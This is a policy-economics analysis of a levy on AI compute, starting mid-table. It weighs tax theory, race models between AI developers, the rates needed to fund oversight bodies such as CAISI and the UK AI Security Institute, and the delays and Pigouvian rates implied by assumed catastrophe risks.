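| 1 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 150.0 | 120.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 225.0 | 180.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 337.5 | 270.0 | 67.5 |

The levy keeps spending a fifth below its untaxed path throughout, but the government's accounts would contain only the last two columns. Officials would see a booming industry and revenue that more than tripled in three years, and they could easily conclude that the levy had no effect. To see the reduction, they would have to estimate what spending would have been without the levy.

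Spending still grows by 50 per cent a year with the levy in place. A constant rate causes a one-off delay, in this case of about six and a half months. Slowing the growth of compute requires a rate that keeps rising. To bring that growth down from 50 to 25 per cent a year, the price including the levy would have to rise by a fifth every year, which means rates of 20, 44 and 73 per cent in the first three years. Revenue would still grow more than fivefold over that period, from about $17 billion to $95 billion.

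### When nobody can make chips faster

So far the seller's price has stayed the same. Now suppose that factories can produce at most one million AI chips this year, because new factories take years to build. Each chip costs $10,000 to make, and at a price of $40,000 buyers want exactly one million. The government introduces a levy of $10,000 per chip.

If the seller still charged $40,000, the levy would raise the total price to $50,000 and some chips would go unsold. The seller earns more by cutting its price to $30,000, so that buyers still pay $40,000 in total and buy all one million chips. The government collects $10 billion and the seller's margin falls from $30,000 to $20,000 a chip, but no developer slows down.

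In economics, a rent is the part of a price that the seller does not need in order to keep supplying the good. Stiglitz advises taxing rents first because doing so distorts nothing. In Ramsey's formula, the supply term becomes infinite when supply cannot respond to price at all, so a treasury should raise all its revenue from such a good if it can. A levy on chips in fixed supply is therefore close to ideal for paying inspectors, but it would not slow an AI race.

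The government would gain less than $10 billion, because the seller would also pay less tax on its profits. If the seller paid all its profits tax in the same country, at a corporate rate of 21 per cent, the government would lose $2.1 billion of that tax. Partha Dasgupta and Stiglitz adjusted Ramsey's formula for this by multiplying the supply term by one minus the rate of profits tax.

A levy that changed nothing this year could still reduce the supply of chips several years later, because a lower margin gives the industry less reason to build factories. The result also depends on how many countries charge the levy. If only one did, the seller could ship its chips to buyers elsewhere for $40,000 and would have little reason to cut its price. Developers in the taxing country would get fewer chips, but the worldwide supply would stay the same.

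A levy on frontier training alone could slow frontier development even if the supply of chips were fixed. Developers of the largest models would face a higher price, and some of their chips would go to untaxed work such as recommender systems or biology models. There are many buyers for such work, since the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. The number of chips that moved would depend on how much frontier developers were willing to pay to keep them.

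### The double dividend

A corrective levy that works also raises money, which may count as a second benefit. Environmental economists have argued over a similar claim about pollution taxes, which they call the double dividend. The first dividend is a cleaner environment, and the second is a less wasteful tax system, because the government can use the revenue to cut taxes that discourage work or saving.

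Goulder (1994), in *Environmental Taxation and the "Double Dividend"*, traces the idea to Gordon Tullock, who published a short paper titled "Excess Benefit" in 1967, and separates three versions of it:

- The weak version holds that using the revenue to cut a harmful tax costs society less than handing it back in fixed payments. Hardly anyone disputes this.
- The intermediate version holds that there is at least one existing tax so harmful that replacing it with a pollution tax would cost nothing, even before counting the cleaner environment.
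- The strong version makes the same claim about typical taxes. If it were true, a government would only need to know that pollution did some harm, not how much.

In *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation* (1994), Bovenberg and de Mooij built a model that undermines the strong version. People in the model earn taxed wages and buy a clean good and a dirty one. The government raises a tax on the dirty good and uses the money to cut the tax on wages.

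An invented example shows why this can leave workers worse off. Households buy ten units of the dirty good, and a new tax adds $1 to the price of each. They cut back to eight units, so the government collects $8 and reduces wage taxes by $8. But they have replaced two units with a substitute they like less, a loss they might value at $1. They are therefore $1 worse off before counting the cleaner air. They get the cleaner air whether they work or not, while an hour's work now buys slightly less, so some of them work less and the government loses wage-tax revenue. The wage-tax cut falls short because of base erosion. If households had kept buying ten units, it would have compensated them in full.

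The result depends on people working more when their real wage after tax rises, which most of the studies available to Goulder found. Where they do, the best pollution tax is lower than the harm. Goulder reports a formula by Bovenberg and Frederick van der Ploeg in which the best tax equals marginal harm divided by what it costs society to raise one more dollar of public money. If the harm is 50 cents and raising a dollar costs $1.25, the best tax is 40 cents. Ian Parry's estimates, which Goulder also cites, typically put the best rate for the United States at between 60 and 90 per cent of the harm. de Mooij and Bovenberg (1994) found that the case for a corrective tax weakens as existing taxes become more costly, so a government's desperate need for money does not strengthen it.

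Jaeger disputes this reading, arguing that the corrective part of the tax always equals the full Pigouvian rate and only the part that raises revenue changes. *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation: Pigou, Taxation, and Pollution*, a reply to Bovenberg and de Mooij, argues that the emphasis on tax rates is misguided. In most of the computer models that Goulder compared, swapping an environmental tax for income tax had a net cost before counting environmental benefits, but one model of the US economy showed a gain.

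A compute levy seems unlikely to produce the strong double dividend, because its base is narrow and much of the burden would probably fall on investment in chips and data centres. In Goulder's model, raising one more dollar from a tax on income from capital wastes 22 cents, compared with 12 cents for a tax on wages. If the levy fell on capital and paid for a cut in wage taxes, raising the same revenue would therefore waste more money.

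Goulder does identify circumstances in which the strong version can hold. One is an existing subsidy, which a new tax can cancel out. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment may be an example, though the state could simply repeal it. Another is a tax that falls largely on rents the government does not already tax. A levy on scarce chips might do this, but only as long as it did not reduce the number of chips in use, so the second dividend would come at the expense of the first.

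When the levy's revenue funds inspectors instead of tax cuts, it saves the tax system very little. By Goulder's figure, replacing $10 million of wage taxes with a costless source of revenue would save about $1.2 million a year.

Supporters of a high rate cannot rely on the revenue to justify it either. Bovenberg (1995) concluded in *Environmental taxation and employment* that the case for environmental taxes should rest on environmental grounds. Likewise, the case for a levy high enough to slow AI development should rest on the harm it prevents. A narrow tax base close to the harm may still be the right choice because, as Goulder points out, it often reduces harm more, though it makes each dollar of revenue more costly to raise.

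Even when a levy's rate is low, its benefit still has to be estimated. In Bovenberg and de Mooij's model, introducing a small pollution tax costs nothing at first, but Goulder cites simulations in which even a very small carbon tax was costly because the existing US tax system was already inefficient. A 0.1 per cent levy on compute would cost little in total, but that cost could still exceed the benefit if the inspectors it funded did not improve safety.

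## What models of a race predict when compute costs more

Tax theory can predict how a single buyer responds to a higher price, but a developer in a race also has to consider what its rivals will buy. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model in which each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A developer with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker rival with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. A disaster leaves every developer with nothing, but each can still improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs. A levy on compute cannot affect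 the race in this model because developers do not buy their capability, as they can in later models.

### When every developer pays

The simplest model with a price is a contest of the kind Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Suppose *n* equal developers compete for a prize *V*, and each developer's chance of winning is its share of all the compute they buy. Developer *i* buys *x<sub>i</sub>* dollars' worth of compute at the price before tax, all of them together buy *X*, and the levy is *t*. The developer's expected profit is

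*Vx<sub>i</sub>*/*X* − (1 + *t*)*x<sub>i</sub>*

It keeps buying until one more dollar of compute adds no more to its expected prize than it costs:

*V*(*X* − *x<sub>i</sub>*)/*X*<sup>2</sup> = 1 + *t*

Since the developers are identical, *X* = *nx*, and each of them buys

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *t*))

Each developer's bill, including the levy, is (1 + *t*)*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*<sup>2</sup>. The right-hand side doesn't contain the levy rate *t*, so developers spend the same amount whatever the rate, and the government receives the fraction *t*/(1 + *t*) of it.

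With three developers and a prize of $90 billion, the results in billions of dollars are:

| Levy | Compute bought by each | Compute bought by all three | Revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 1% | 19.8 | 59.4 | 0.6 | 60.0 |
| 25% | 16.0 | 48.0 | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 400% | 4.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 |

In this contest, slowing developers and raising money do not conflict, because a higher rate always reduces compute and increases revenue, as it does with an elasticity of 1 in the previous section.

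The levy also leaves the developers' expected profit unchanged. Each has a one-in-three chance of $90 billion and spends $20 billion whatever the levy rate, so it expects a profit of $10 billion. Each buys less compute, but so do its rivals, so its chance of winning stays the same. The companies that sell chips and data-centre time lose the money instead. If the contest is a fair picture of the industry, developers should have little objection to a levy that all of them pay, while their suppliers should object strongly.

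The simple contest model predicts who wins but not when. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how long three developers take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The stock of compute doubles every six months, and the pace depends on the square root of research compute, so a cut in compute slows development less than proportionally. When the developers reduce the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 25 per cent, the transition takes 22.1 months instead of 18. Gan does not include a levy, but one that halved research compute throughout would have the same effect. In the simple contest model, halving compute takes a levy of 100 per cent, so a levy at that rate would delay the transition by about four months. Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

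### When only some developers pay

Now suppose there are two developers and only one pays the levy. Each still buys until another dollar of compute is worth no more than it costs. The developer that pays faces a price of 1 + *t* and its rival a price of 1, so the rival buys 1 + *t* times as much compute. The chance that the paying developer wins falls from one half to

1 / (2 + *t*)

If only one developer pays the levy, at a rate of 100 per cent, it has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the prize is again $90 billion, it buys $10 billion of compute and its rival buys $20 billion, whereas each would have bought $22.5 billion without the levy. The rival buys slightly less because its opponent is weaker. The rival's expected profit rises from $22.5 billion to $40 billion, while the paying developer's falls from $22.5 billion to $10 billion. A developer that would not mind a common levy therefore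 has good reason to oppose a levy that only it pays, or to move somewhere that does not charge it.

With *n* developers, the chance that developer *i* wins is 1 − (*n* − 1)*c<sub>i</sub>*/*C*, where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the price it pays for compute and *C* is the sum of all the developers' prices. For a race between three developers, the table shows the effects of a 50 per cent levy on one, two or all of them, with compute and revenue in billions of dollars.

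| Developers that pay | Chance of winning, each that pays | Chance of winning, each that does not | Total compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 60.0 | 0 |
| One | 14% | 43% | 51.4 | 3.7 |
| Two | 25% | 50% | 45.0 | 11.3 |
| Three | 33% | – | 40.0 | 20.0 |

If two American developers paid the levy and a foreign one did not, the foreign developer's chance of winning would rise from one in three to one in two. Total compute would still fall by a quarter. Whether that made the world safer would depend largely on how careful the foreign developer was. If only one developer paid, it would do much worse, and at a rate of 100 per cent it would drop out.

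In both partly covered cases, the developers that do not pay the levy each buy more than the $20 billion they would have bought without it, whereas with two developers the rival buys less. Similarly, Gan finds that when a single developer decides to slow down, its rivals slow down slightly too if the prize is large compared with what a developer is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three developers, the threshold is a prize three times that worth. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

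### Whether dearer compute makes AI safer

A levy could reduce the amount of compute and still leave the world less safe, because developers also use compute to make their models safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance, *X<sub>p</sub>*, and safety, *X<sub>s</sub>*. The results are

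*p* = *BX<sub>p</sub>*<sup>*β*</sup>

*s* = *AX<sub>s</sub>*<sup>*α*</sup>*p*<sup>−*θ*</sup>

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes a system safer.

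A developer's chance of winning, *q<sub>i</sub>*, is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so the probability that nobody does, *σ*, is the product of *s*/(1 + *s*) over all developers. Developer *i* then tries to maximise

*u<sub>i</sub>* = *σq<sub>i</sub>* − (1 − *σ*)*d<sub>i</sub>* − *r*(*X<sub>s,i</sub>* + *X<sub>p,i</sub>*)

The prize is worth 1, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the developer's own loss from a disaster. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

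No simple formula solves these equations, so Jensen and colleagues solved them by computer. Their program starts with a guess at what each developer buys, then repeatedly finds each developer's best reply to the others until no one's choice changes. They checked each finding at many combinations of parameters, mostly with two developers. They call the findings robust observations and do not claim to have proved them.

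For a levy that everyone pays, the main finding is that dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*

(A sentence in the paper's introduction gives a different condition, but the formal claim, the algebra and the graph all agree on this one.) The reason becomes visible when the first equation is put into the second:

*s* = (*A*/*B*<sup>*θ*</sup>)*X<sub>s</sub>*<sup>*α*</sup>*X<sub>p</sub>*<sup>−*θβ*</sup>

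Multiplying the compute used for performance and the compute used for safety by the same number *c* multiplies *s* by *c*<sup>*α* − *θβ*</sup>. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is *θ* = 1, and a developer halves both uses. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of safety fall by 16 per cent. If *θ* is 1.5, they rise by 19 per cent. For a developer that starts with a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the chance falls to 88.3 per cent in the first case and rises to 91.5 per cent in the second. These figures assume that both uses shrink in proportion. In the full equilibrium, developers would also change how they divide their compute between performance and safety, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

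A levy could therefore do harm if extra compute improves safety through safety work more than it reduces safety through performance work. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate *θ*. They suggest it may be low for self-driving cars, because few people would buy an unsafe one, and they cite a study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. We can't infer much about catastrophic risk from either example. Someone who expects much more capable models to be much harder to control believes that *θ* is high, which in this model is a reason to make compute more expensive.

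The other three findings concern discounts for one developer, and they bear on any levy with exemptions:

- A large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can afford to concentrate on safety. Smaller discounts can reduce safety. A high levy with one exemption would also weaken the rivals, but the exempt developer would still pay the ordinary price for its own compute.
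- If one developer gets more performance from its compute, a discount for it does more for safety than a discount for its rival when *θ* is high, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. At low values of *θ*, if any developer can cause a disaster, the weaker developer is the better choice.
- If one developer thinks safety is far more expensive than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, a discount for the worried developer is better. If the two differ only a little, helping the worried one can backfire.

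The second finding complicates the case for Zvi Mowshowitz's steeply rising tax on training runs, which would charge the leader most and narrow its lead. When *θ* is high, the higher price would tend to improve safety but the narrower lead would tend to reduce it, and the paper does not test the two together.

Exempting developers with a reputation for caution does not reliably make the race safer either. When Jensen and colleagues defined a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster, they often found it safer to help its less careful rival. A careful developer that falls behind compromises less on safety than a less careful one does.

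### Penalties for carelessness and rewards for care

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied incentives that, unlike a flat levy, treat careful and careless developers differently. In their model, a developer that skips safety precautions moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

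If careless developers are *s* times as fast as careful ones, careful development is better for the group when the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*, but developers choose it on their own only above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful. In this range, penalties that slow careless developers usually reduce carelessness at least as well as rewards that speed up careful ones. Below 33 per cent, taking the risk is better for the group, so strong penalties suppress useful innovation. Rewards do not have this drawback, so Han and colleagues consider them safer when the level of risk is unknown.

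Jensen and colleagues describe these incentives as government taxes and subsidies, which goes further than the original model. In that model, careful developers impose the penalties themselves, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, which slows them somewhat and raises no public revenue. A flat levy that slowed both kinds of developer by the same proportion would change neither *s* nor the range in which carelessness spreads. To use this result, a government would have to vary the levy with a developer's conduct, perhaps through a rebate for passing a safety audit.

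### Races that continue at a loss

Several models from 2025 and 2026 consider the possibility that developers keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit each firm whether or not it raced, so each prefers to race for a chance of winning.

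In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the same critical size. A levy that left each firm with less compute would therefore always slow the race. It would also reduce the risk in a crowded market, but could increase it when there are few firms, since firms with more resources may use some of them for safety. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and can include limiting the number of competitors. Today's handful of frontier developers could be above or below the critical size.

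Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy spends *I* and takes most of the value, and the other gets a share *S*. A disaster would do both players the same harm, *D*, so the size of *D* does not affect the choice between going first and going second. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives two thresholds that follow from this. If *π* is the probability that deployment goes well, a player will rush to deploy once AGI is worth more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

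Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is $10 billion, *D* is $1 trillion, *S* is a quarter and *π* is 90 per cent. Players rush to deploy once AGI is worth $22 billion, although deployment loses money on average until AGI is worth $163 billion. A $10 billion charge on the first player to deploy raises these thresholds to $44 billion and $178 billion, so the dangerous range between them barely narrows. Closing it takes a charge of $190 billion, nineteen times the original cost. A charge that both players had paid before either deployed would change nothing, because it would not affect the choice between first and second place.

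Kapelko's own proposal comes closer to a corrective levy that also raises money. A voluntary body would help developers share compute and data, charge them for each deal, and spend the proceeds on research into keeping AI under control. The fee would equal the extra expected damage from the faster progress the deal allows. But developers would pay it only if arranging the deal themselves would cost more, so if the danger were large enough, a fee equal to the damage would drive them away.

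The plan also fails if too much of the funded research makes models more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that enlarging the scheme does not help in that case. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers did not change their speed. But they respond by racing faster, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent, and a quarter of the benefit is lost. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist Charles Jones raised the question in 2025 of whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax might also need to be high enough to stop developers from speeding up in response to that research.

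In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide when to stop advancing their technology. After one firm stops, the other continues until the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. A tax that took the same share of all profits would not change that percentage, so the firms would stop no sooner. A levy on compute could make them stop sooner by making each advance more expensive, although the model does not include a price for compute.

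Whether firms stop also depends on whether they can see each other stop. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Even a low oversight fee could help, because the tax returns would record who was still buying compute. But when firms trust each other only moderately, finding out faster can at first make matters worse, since each would rather wait for the other to stop first.

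### Assumptions that change the answer

In the contest with equal developers, a levy can serve both purposes, but this result assumes that no developer enters or leaves. Jensen and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that their model probably describes entry and exit poorly. Suppose each of the three developers in the $90 billion contest also has a fixed cost of $8 billion, of which $5 billion is for compute. Without a levy, each expects to make $2 billion. A levy of 100 per cent adds $5 billion to the fixed cost, so each would lose $3 billion, and one of them leaves. Total compute and levy revenue are then $32.5 billion each, compared with $45 billion each if all three had stayed.

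A developer's exit helps to slow the race but reduces the revenue from the levy. The slowdown could be large. In Gan's scenario, having two developers instead of three lengthens the race from 18 months to almost 28 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 53. The levy would also leave fewer developers with more power. A smaller field is not always safer, however. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that too few firms may enter when each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments, and a levy on newcomers would reduce entry further.

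Jensen and colleagues also simplify by treating compute as the only input. They chose compute partly because a developer can add chips more easily than researchers when prices change. If developers responded to a levy by hiring more researchers, performance would fall by less than compute did.

The models also assume developers know more than they do. In Jensen's model, developers may disagree about how hard safety is, but each knows exactly what the others believe. According to Gan's paper on safety research, Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2023 that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ. Even when developers share the same beliefs, more than one outcome may be stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, if players must be either always safe or always unsafe, both all-safe and all-unsafe play are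 stable when the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 per cent. A levy might move developers from one to the other or have no effect, and the price alone would not be enough to predict which.

The prize matters most for how much revenue a levy raises. A levy on every developer leaves their spending unchanged as long as each one's chances depend only on how much compute it has relative to its rivals, because raising every price by the same proportion does not alter anyone's relative position. This holds even if the prize does not go to a single winner. Revenue also depends on how decisive compute is. In Gan's scenario, making a head start half as decisive cuts the share of compute used for research from 50 to 8 per cent, which would leave a levy on research compute much less to tax.

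The result fails if the prize grows with compute, as it would if better models attracted more customers or automated more work. For example, if the prize is proportional to the square root of all the compute the developers buy, the elasticity is 2. Raising the levy above 100 per cent then slows the race further but brings in less money.

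## What rate each purpose would need

At the present level of spending, a levy of about 0.1 per cent would pay for far more AI oversight than governments now provide. To delay frontier development by a year, the levy might have to be 400 per cent or higher. Budgets and company accounts support the 0.1 per cent figure fairly well, but the 400 per cent figure depends on assumptions about growth and elasticity that could easily be wrong.

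### The rate for oversight

The capital spending of the largest AI buyers can stand in for the tax base when converting an oversight budget into a rate. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected in late October to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, a range with a midpoint of $730 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion. Using that total would lower every oversight rate by about an eighth.

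The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A pending bill would give it $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the office would need.

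Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, which could cover several years. If all of it came in one year, the institute would have about $250 million that year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Belfield's model for an international inspectorate, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million (roughly $500 million) a year, which also pays for much besides inspections. The cost of the EU's AI Office is harder to isolate because the office is part of the European Commission. If it cost as much as the British institute, it would need the same levy rate.

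The table shows the levy that would cover each budget and what it would add to the price of a $40,000 AI chip.

| Budget | Amount | Rate on $730 billion | Added to a $40,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 0.0014% | $0.55 |
| CAISI, pending bill | $20 million | 0.0027% | $1.10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $89 million | 0.012% | $4.85 |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate | $100 million | 0.014% | $5.48 |
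| IAEA, regular budget | about $500 million | 0.07% | $27 |
| UN fund for AI, if raised in one year | $3 billion | 0.41% | $164 |

The UN fund would not pay for oversight and is in the table only for scale. Secretary-General António Guterres called the fund's $3 billion target "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026).

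A single levy would need to raise about $780 million a year, or 0.11 per cent of the four companies' capital spending, to fund CAISI at Obernolte's figure, the British institute, a European office of the same size and an inspectorate as large as the IAEA.

A real levy would apply to less than the full $730 billion of spending. Some of that money is not spent on AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capital spending in the third quarter. No single country could tax all of the spending either. Even if only a third were taxable, a rate of about 0.3 per cent would fund all four bodies.

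The choice of base matters much more if the levy falls only on frontier developers. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a levy of 0.2 per cent on that budget would raise $100 million. Its final training runs cost about $500 million in 2024, and a levy on a base of that size would need a rate of 20 per cent to raise the same amount.

A percentage levy would also have kept up with the industry better than Congress has. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. A rate that raised $10 million then would raise about $29 million in 2026. *Advanced AI*, Juijn's 2024 report for European policymakers, recommended for a similar reason that the AI Office plan its hiring and enforcement around the growth of compute.

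More money could help CAISI recruit testers who can earn much more at a private company, but it would not remove every obstacle to oversight. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that developers have no legal duty to listen to the office, and that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models in June.

### How much delay a levy buys

A levy makes developers buy less compute than they otherwise would. While compute keeps growing, they still eventually reach the amount they would have bought without the levy, and the delay is the extra time this takes.

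Suppose the largest training run uses *C* operations today and grows by a factor of *g* each year. Without a levy, its size after *T* years is

*Cg*<sup>*T*</sup>

With a levy at rate *t* and an elasticity of *e*, the run is smaller by the same factor as in the earlier formula for the tax base:

*Cg*<sup>*T*</sup>(1 + *t*)<sup>−*e*</sup>

The taxed developer reaches the untaxed size *d* years late, when the extra growth has made up for the reduction:

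*g*<sup>*d*</sup>(1 + *t*)<sup>−*e*</sup> = 1

Taking logarithms gives the delay:

*d* = *e* ln(1 + *t*) / ln *g*

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the elasticity is 1, a 2 per cent levy delays development by ln(1.02)/ln(5) = 0.0123 years, or 4.5 days. A one-year delay requires 1 + *t* to equal 5, or a levy of 400 per cent.

Developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Juijn uses "effective compute" to mean the amount that a model's capabilities would have required without those improvements. Assuming algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year, and the delay in reaching a given capability is about 40 per cent shorter.

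| Levy | Delay, compute alone | Delay, with efficiency included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 2% | 4.5 days | 2.7 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 13 days |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 400% | 12 months | 7.1 months |

With efficiency gains included, delaying development by a full year would take a levy of 1,400 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because researchers use compute to test new algorithms and a levy might slow that work too.

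The elasticity matters even more than the growth rate. These are the levies that would buy one year:

| Elasticity | Compute alone | With efficiency included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,400% | 22,400% |
| 1 | 400% | 1,400% |
| 2 | 124% | 287% |

Nobody would enact a levy of 22,400 per cent. If developers respond that weakly to price, a government that wants a year's delay would have to limit compute directly.

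Growth may also slow, and then the same levy would cause a longer delay. Juijn put the historical growth of training compute at 4.2 times a year, which would lengthen the delay from a 100 per cent levy to 5.8 months. Juijn estimated that keeping up that pace until 2030 would probably require more than 25 times as many AI chips a year as in 2023. If growth fell to a doubling each year, then, leaving efficiency aside, a 100 per cent levy would cause a delay of one year.

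The delay happens only once. Suppose that without a levy a developer would carry out a training run of a certain size in January 2028 and one five times larger in January 2029. With a 100 per cent levy, it would carry them out in June 2028 and June 2029. The runs are still a year apart, so the people trying to make each new generation of models safe have no more time between generations than before. They gain five months in total, which could be valuable if they had a particular task to finish.

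A levy that kept rising to slow the growth of training compute would soon reach extreme rates. With an elasticity of 1, cutting that growth from fivefold to two-and-a-half-fold a year would require the price of compute, including the levy, to double every year. The rate would be 100 per cent in the first year, 300 in the second, 700 in the third and 1,500 in the fourth. If lawmakers then repealed the levy, developers could return to their old growth path as fast as chip factories and power stations allowed.

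The formula also assumes that developers respond at once. But Congress would debate a high levy for months, and companies would have a strong reason to buy chips before it took effect. A levy announced long in advance could therefore speed up development at first.

With an elasticity of 1 and spending of $730 billion a year without the levy, a 100 per cent levy would raise $365 billion a year, more than 450 times the cost of the four oversight bodies. A 2 per cent levy would raise about $14 billion, some 18 times what the oversight bodies need. It would delay development by less than a week, so it would make sense mainly as a source of general revenue.

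### The rate that matches the expected harm

Pigou's rule starts from the expected harm, not from a target for delay.

Suppose each additional $1 billion of compute adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, or $100 million. That is a tenth of the $1 billion, so the corrective levy is 10 per cent.

The next table varies the probability tenfold in each direction. The last column applies each row's probability to every billion of the $730 billion the four companies plan to spend in 2026, because a yearly risk is easier to judge than a risk per billion dollars.

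| Added chance of disaster per $1 billion | Expected harm | Levy | Delay, compute alone | Chance of disaster from $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | 1% | 2 days | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 10% | 22 days | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 100% | 5.2 months | 7% |

Informed people could easily disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred, and they should therefore disagree about the levy by the same factor. The levy also rises in proportion to the assumed loss. The table uses $10 trillion, which is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and anyone who has human extinction in mind would use a far larger number. With a loss of $100 trillion, each rate in the table would be ten times higher.

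A levy of 400 per cent matches the expected harm if each $1 billion of compute adds a 1-in-2,500 chance of the $10 trillion disaster. To support such a high levy on these grounds, someone would have to believe that the spending planned for 2026 carries about a one-in-four risk of that disaster.

Even the lowest of these rates is well above the 0.11 per cent that would pay for the four oversight bodies. The two rates would be equal only if the added chance of disaster were about 1 in 9 million per $1 billion. A government could still reasonably start with the oversight fee and raise the rate later, since inspectors might learn more about the risk.

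A single rate for all compute would be wrong if the danger came from a small part of it. Suppose a tenth of all compute, used for frontier research and training, caused all the harm in the central example. The right levy would be 100 per cent on that tenth and nothing on the rest. A 10 per cent levy on all compute would raise the same sum if nobody changed their purchases, but it would charge too little for the dangerous work and too much for harmless uses such as weather forecasting.

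The example also leaves out any danger from developing AI too quickly. If safety researchers have too little time to understand one model before the next arrives, the benefit of a delay would justify a higher rate, but only if someone used the extra time well.

### When a low rate hurts

A levy of 2 or 3 per cent can take a large share of a company's profit, even though it looks harmless in the delay formula. If the levy is on revenue, that share is the rate divided by the profit margin. A 3 per cent levy takes 20 per cent of the profit of a company with a 15 per cent margin, and all the profit of a company with a 3 per cent margin. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) of the Tax Foundation calculate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a 4 per cent tax on gross receipts can equal 40 to 200 per cent of a firm's net income, depending on its expenses.

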